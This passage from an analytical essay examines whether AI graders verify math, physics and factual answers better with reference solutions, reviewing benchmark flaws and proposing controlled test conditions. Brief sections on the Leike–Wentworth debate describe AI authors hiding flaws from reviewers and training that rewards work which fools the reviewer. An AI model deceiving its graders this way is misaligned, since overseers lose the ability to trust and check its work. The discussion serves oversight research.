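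Direct grading still did better than chance on problems that the model almost never solved, which would not happen if the model graded only by silently solving the problem. But as the problems got harder, the gap between the scores it gave to right and wrong solutions shrank sharply, while the gap in how useful those solutions were as examples did not. On easier contest problems, direct grading was the better method, with an AUC of 0.691 for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.640 when solutions were judged by their usefulness. The model could solve many of the problems related to these easier ones whichever example it had seen.

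Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that were rated above average by direct grading but below average by the usefulness score. Of these, 71 percent were missing steps that a reader would need to follow the argument. Such a solution can look complete to a grader, but it offers little to someone who tries to reuse it.

The method doesn't need the answer to the problem being tested, but it needs answers to related problems. In this study, the mathematicians supplied them, at a cost of about $600 per problem with its variants. The researchers also had models write related problems and kept those on which three strong models agreed. The method still beat direct grading on these, but this is weaker evidence because models also supplied the labels of right and wrong.

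### The dispute over whether checking is easier

In 2022, Leike and Wentworth took opposite sides on the general claim. Both research AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defended a plan by OpenAI, where he then worked, to build an AI system that does alignment research. People would concentrate on evaluating that research instead of doing it themselves, which only helps if evaluating is easier. Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same idea as a common theme in proposals to have AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

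Leike argues from examples. If P ≠ NP, many formal problems are harder to solve than to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies can judge an employee's work in far less time than it took to do. Leike's closest parallel to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet in an experiment two committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

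Two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them, so the conference's 77 percent agreement gives a κ of only about 0.39. Agreement also does not show that the decisions were correct, because both committees can make the same mistake.

Leike names several exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than solving. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours. An author who wants to deceive can make work much harder to evaluate, for instance by hiding a flaw in the source of randomness used to train a model. If a piece of code isn't safe to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is hidden in it. Leike grants that the cases supporting the claim don't prove it for alignment research, but adds that if it failed there, human researchers would struggle too, because nobody could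 convince others that a solution works.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. People who think about P and NP think about problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, because an empty program will do, but deciding whether someone else's program will stop can be extremely hard, and no method works for every program.

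If it isn't clear that a program stops, the person who asked for it can reject it and demand a simpler one. This works against a careless author, but a hostile one could write a program that seems certain to stop and doesn't. A second reviewer might point out the trick, and confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. But approving a program requires knowing that no flaws remain, and a list of confirmed flaws can't establish that.

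Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts Wentworth's views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers checking generally easy, which would make it safe to delegate most work. Leike's claim requires only that checking be easier than doing the work. A buyer may miss a refrigerator's defects even though spotting them is far easier than building a better refrigerator. Whether such checking is good enough depends on how much harm an unnoticed defect can do.

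One objection in a discussion of Leike's earlier essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that if developers reward an AI system for research that looks promising to a reviewer, they also reward research that fools the reviewer. Training on the reviewer's judgments then makes the system's work harder to check.

### Cheap checks and checks that repeat the work

The experiments support Leike's view where answers are easy to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but only a look at each row, column and box to check. Lu and colleagues found comparatively high verifier gains on Sudoku and on 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which one sets variables to true or false so that every clause on a list contains at least one true statement. One checks a solution by reading down the list. Verifier gains were also comparatively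 high on school and competition mathematics, perhaps because a grader can substitute a proposed answer into the problem.

Gains were lower on the knowledge and science questions. A grader needs much the same knowledge to judge whether an option is correct as to choose it, so checking means answering the question again. Lu and colleagues say the same about multiplying two matrices, but a shortcut exists for that task. In the 1970s Rusins Freivalds showed that one can multiply both the original matrices and the proposed product by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes far less arithmetic than the full multiplication. So a model may not use a quick check even when one exists.

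Proofs fall in between. Checking whether one line follows from another is a local task, and GPT-5 did it well for most of the steps in *Hard2Verify*. A missing case is harder to notice because there is no faulty line to find. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided the possibilities into cases but left out a range of values, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. To catch the omission, a grader has to work out the full list of cases, which is part of solving the problem.

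None of these studies trained an author to deceive its grader, so they don't test Wentworth's hardest cases. Even so, graders caught far fewer mistakes when the author was stronger. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves would always be in that position. Leike's plan gives human evaluators AI assistance, while the graders in these experiments worked alone and could not run code or look anything up. The results therefore bear more on unaided checking than on Leike's plan.

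Whether a grader can check a solution easily or must redo the work also affects how to interpret any gain from giving it the correct answer. A grader that checks the rows and columns of a Sudoku should gain almost nothing from the solved grid. On a graduate-level science question, the correct option may replace nearly all the work. Lu's team tested graders on both kinds of task, but only without the answer, so we can't tell from their data whether the gains differ in this way.

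## Faults in the test data, and the controls that address them

A benchmark can create or hide a difference between the blind and reference conditions, whatever the grader's ability. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with olympiad experience mark more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. They set aside 292 to test graders, and eight models graded these with and without the correct solution. Having the solution changed the models' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. GPT-5 fell from 89.3 to 89.0 percent, and a small model, R1-Qwen3-8B, rose from 70.7 to 75.4 percent.

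The researchers conclude that having the solution does little to help a grader find errors. They may be right, but superficial cues and wrong labels in the test data could also explain why graders performed similarly with and without it.

### Superficial cues

Mahdavi and colleagues tried to grade the same 292 proofs without doing any mathematics. They used a small language model to turn each problem and its proof into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. The classifier was right 75.3 percent of the time, almost 5 points more than Claude Sonnet 4. They also wrote a rule that needs no training. It accepts a proof only if there are three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1 percent of the time, against 61.4 percent for GPT-4.1.

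Both methods exploit imbalances in the data. Language models often fail at geometry, so rejecting every proof about a triangle works well. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote more correct proofs than the other models did, and they usually separate the sections of a proof with three hyphens. A proof with these hyphens is therefore more likely to be correct, because one of OpenAI's models probably wrote it.

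A grader that rejected every proof would score almost as well as the rule. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36 percent of the test proofs are correct, so this grader would score 64 percent, one point below the rule and above GPT-4.1. (Mahdavi and colleagues list a lower baseline, 53.2 percent.) The embedding classifier is better evidence of a fault because it beats this grader by 11 points.

A blind grader that relies on cues like these can score well without checking anything, so giving it a correct solution can raise its score less. Balancing the data reduces this problem. Mahdavi and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in their final-answer test, so a grader that guesses from the topic or the author is right only half the time. Other cues may remain, since a model's failed attempts could be longer or more hedged than its successful ones.

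Balance is harder to achieve with proofs because correct proofs of hard problems are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues also used 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, their most reliably labeled data. Even in this set, Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs, so a grader could again do well by recognizing which proofs were Gemini's.

### Wrong labels

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human labels on 87.7 percent of the 292 proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues compare this with an estimated accuracy of 90.4 percent for the human labelers, and conclude that the test leaves too little room to evaluate strong graders. But 90.4 percent is how often two people agreed when they marked the same proof, which happened for about a tenth of the corpus. If each person errs independently with probability *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

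0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Dekoninck and colleagues calculate that this gives an *e* of about 0.05. A perfect grader would therefore agree with about 95 percent of the labels, and GPT-OSS-120B could still improve by about 7 points, not 3.

Wrong labels also make a gain look smaller. If a grader's true accuracy is *t*, then

measured accuracy = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*

With *e* at 0.05, a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 9. The small number of proofs matters more, because it leaves a margin of error of 3.5 to 5.6 points either way on each grader's accuracy. A true gain of 2 or 3 points would therefore be hard to detect.

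The calculation assumes that the labelers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Most disagreements arose because one person overlooked an error, but both can miss a well-hidden one and agree on a wrong label. If the correct solution then helps a grader notice that error, the test counts the grader's correct rejection as a mistake, and providing the solution appears to make grading less accurate.

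Noise can't explain the results for the weaker graders. Without the solution, R1-Qwen3-8B scored 24 points below the 95 percent ceiling, and adding the solution raised its score by less than 5 points. This is fair evidence that a correct solution without a marking scheme did little to help that model judge these proofs.

### Wrong and incomplete references

The reference answer can be faulty. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists trace 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks to their source. The model was at fault in only 19 cases. In 194, the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a right answer. In one of those 95, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

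For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, so faults are probably less common among the remaining questions. Faults are still common, however, and the physicists had to exclude 86 of the 202 physics questions they took from Humanity's Last Exam. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) also cites a review by the research group Epoch AI that found errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems.

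The effect of a wrong reference on the measured gain depends on who labels the candidates. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a grader knows the true answer to all 100. For each of those 10, the candidate is either right or agrees with the wrong reference. The grader judges all 100 candidates correctly without seeing the references, but misjudges those 10 when given the references because it follows them.

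| Source of the labels | Blind score | Score with the reference | Reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own references | 90% | 100% | +10 points |
| Experts who find the true answers | 100% | 90% | −10 points |

In the first row, the grader appears to need help even though it could answer every question correctly on its own. Checking the labels against the references wouldn't reveal the fault, because both come from the same source.

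A reference can also be correct but incomplete, for example when it lists only some of the acceptable answers to a question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared a grader given only the reference answers with human judgments of 624 answers to factual questions. The grader wrongly rejected 66 answers, mostly where the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 5.

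A better grader wouldn't necessarily fix this. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that a dataset had marked wrong because they disagreed with its references, but that people judged right after checking the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, graders with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while graders that saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

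A benchmark builder might ask a language model to list all acceptable answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much worse at this than at judging answers one at a time. In one test, models with 3 to 72 billion parameters received 15 words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. They either judged single words or listed all the words that fit. F1 rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

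Omissions were the most common error, and they are hard to catch in review because the reviewer has to think of the missing answer rather than question one already on the list. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists, models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions.

The models in these tests wrote their lists without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01 on a task with a simple rule. Reasoning helped less reliably when models wrote tests for programs, a task which had no simple rule. Without reasoning, their tests accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, often because the tests included requirements that were not in the task.

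One remedy is to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard the set if the program fails. This reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92 percent to at most 5 percent, but left only 5 to 39 percent of the sets. A benchmark builder could similarly check a list of acceptable answers against correct answers from another source.

### Solutions the grader has memorized

If a grader was trained on the problem and its answer, the blind condition isn't really blind. Supplying the answer then adds little, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the grader checks well without help.

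Some models can answer public problems without reading the whole question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems when given the full text and 14.2 percent when given only the first 40 percent. The answers are whole numbers up to 999, so lucky guesses can't explain the 14.2 percent. On MATH-500, another public set, the model solved 68.5 percent with the full text and 31.0 percent with the first 40 percent.

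A common test for memorization gives the model the beginning of a problem and checks whether it can complete the text word for word. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 exactly. But *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that models can pass this test on problems they have never seen, because the end of a problem is sometimes predictable. When models were given the first 80 percent of the text, the test flagged 6.2 percent of the AIME 2026 problems as memorized, though these problems are newer than every model tested.

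The test can also miss memorization. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gave 11 graders the openings of public student essays and found no sign that any of them had memorized the essays. It concludes only that there was no detectable word-for-word memorization. A grader could remember the answer to a problem, or the main idea of a proof, without being able to recite the text.

Writing new questions is safer. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners wrote the questions and model answers before anyone took the test. The graders may still have known the relevant law, which is public, but they couldn't have memorized the answers.

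Where new questions aren't available, an evaluator can estimate the largest effect memorization could have by supplying the correct solutions, as Dekoninck and colleagues did. If having a full solution in the prompt hardly helps a model, having memorized it is unlikely to help more. The argument is sound, but the estimate relies on the same noisy labels and unbalanced proofs as the rest of their test.

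### Prompts that change along with the reference

Adding a reference usually means changing the instructions too, and wording alone can affect the verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 graders pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words, and the rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. To separate this effect from random variation, a test of references needs to do what *JudgeSense* did and measure how often each grader agrees with itself when it receives the identical prompt twice.

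Prompt wording can matter more than the reference, as it did for Mahdavi and colleagues' main grader on the 2025 competition proofs. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their comparisons by using prompts that differed only in the block of added material. In one comparison, they showed a grader factual answers with and without the question. It wrongly flagged 54 percent of right answers when it saw the question and 20 percent when it didn't. The question may have led it to act as a silent solver, but the wording of the two prompts also differed, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which change caused the difference.

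### A set of conditions that separates the explanations

A stronger test uses the same prompt in every condition and changes only a block of notes within it. The model is told to judge whether the candidate is correct and that the notes "may be incomplete, wrong or irrelevant". The example question in the table is to write 16/64 in lowest terms.

| Condition | Notes in the prompt | Compare with | What the contrast isolates |
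|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | None | Chance | What the grader can do unaided |
| Final answer only | "1/4" | No reference | The value of knowing the result, which the grader can use by matching |
| Full solution | "Divide 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4" | Final answer only | What the steps add to the result |
| Marking scheme only | "One point for dividing top and bottom by the same number, one for reaching lowest terms" | No reference | The value of knowing what a good answer must contain |
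| Wrong reference | "Divide 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/3" | Full solution | How far the grader follows the notes when they are false |
| Unrelated text of equal length | A solution to a different problem, as long as the full solution | No reference | The effect of a longer prompt and of having something to compare with |

Results from Kumar and colleagues show why the last condition matters. Giving a grader the source passages for an answer raised the share of errors it found from 60.7 to 92.3 percent. Giving it passages of the same length that belonged to a different answer still raised the share to 76.1 percent, so almost half of the apparent benefit didn't depend on the right passages. The wrong passages made the grader more likely to report errors whether or not they existed, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas with the right passages they fell to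 7.5.

The notes need a neutral label, because a grader may treat unrelated text as a false reference if the prompt presents it as the reference. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), replacing the reference with one for a different question reversed 34 to 50 percent of verdicts on one set of questions. A false solution presented as correct also had a large effect on Yeadon and colleagues' physics graders. But graders may rely less on notes that they are told could be wrong, so the results don't predict how well a grader would apply an answer key in ordinary use.

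A marking scheme must not contain the answer, or this condition will also measure matching. The scheme must also be clear, and it should come from the people who label the candidates, since graders do worse with a scheme that differs from the one the experts used. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that small phrasing problems in its marking schemes often misled graders and were a major cause of disagreement with the human grades.

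The test should include candidates that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. If every candidate with the right answer is also well reasoned, a grader can get a perfect score just by matching answers, even when the notes are changed. For example, striking out the 6 in both numbers of 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is invalid.

Such candidates also occur naturally. Dekoninck and colleagues examined solutions to competition problems that have final answers and found that OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 percent of its accuracy when its reasoning also had to be correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 percent. People have to label these candidates because the final answer doesn't show whether they are correct.

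The evaluator should also ask the grader to solve each question alone, preferably ten times or more, and report the results separately for questions it solves and questions it never solves. Krumdick and colleagues split questions similarly but allowed only one attempt per question.

Finally, the evaluator should report error rates separately for right and wrong candidates. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a grader given the reference answer wrongly flagged only 4.4 percent of right answers, which is easy to achieve because a right answer repeats the reference. They think it is fairer to compare the share of wrong answers caught, which was 88.2 percent with the reference answer and 85.0 percent with background information instead. Comparing right and wrong candidates for the same question also prevents differences in question difficulty from inflating the score.

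### An invented grader

The following example is invented. A grader judges candidates for 1,000 questions, none of which it solved in ten attempts. Each question has three candidates: a sound solution, one with a wrong answer, and one that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. The wrong answer matches the one in the wrong reference. The first three columns of figures give the share of each kind of candidate that the grader accepts.

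| Notes | Sound | Wrong answer | Faulty reasoning | Accuracy, sound or wrong answer | Accuracy, sound or faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Final answer | 95% | 5% | 92% | 95% | 51.5% |
| Full solution | 95% | 5% | 55% | 95% | 70% |
| Marking scheme | 80% | 40% | 45% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Wrong reference | 20% | 85% | 15% | 17.5% | 52.5% |
| Unrelated text | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 55% |

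When given the final answer, the grader accepts 92 percent of the candidates with faulty reasoning, up from 60 percent without it, and can hardly tell them from the sound solutions (last column). An ordinary test would miss this because it would include only the sound solutions and the wrong answers. Supplying the final answer raises accuracy on these from 60 to 95 percent, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the grader checks well once somebody else has solved the problem.

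Giving the grader the full solution raises its accuracy on faulty reasoning to 70 percent, so it uses the steps. It may be checking them, or only looking for differences from the reference. The results with the wrong reference suggest that it is only looking for differences, because it then accepts 85 percent of the wrong candidates and only 20 percent of the sound ones. To test this, the evaluator could add sound candidates that use a different method from the reference and see whether the grader rejects them.

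The marking scheme contains no answer to match, but it still raises accuracy on faulty reasoning by 12.5 points. The grader could evidently find some of these faults when told what to look for. A general marking scheme might therefore improve blind grading even when nobody knows the answer.

Unrelated text makes the grader stricter with all three kinds of candidate but doesn't change either accuracy. An evaluator who tested only wrong candidates would therefore conclude that the text helped, while testing only sound candidates would suggest that it did harm.

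Suppose the grader also judges 1,000 questions that it always solves, and the final answer raises its accuracy on these by only 2 points. The gain across all 2,000 questions would be 18.5 points. That average describes neither group, and it would change if the evaluator chose easier questions. For problems that nobody has solved, the most relevant results come from questions the grader does not solve and judges without notes. On these, it accepts 70 percent of the sound solutions and 60 percent of those with faulty reasoning.
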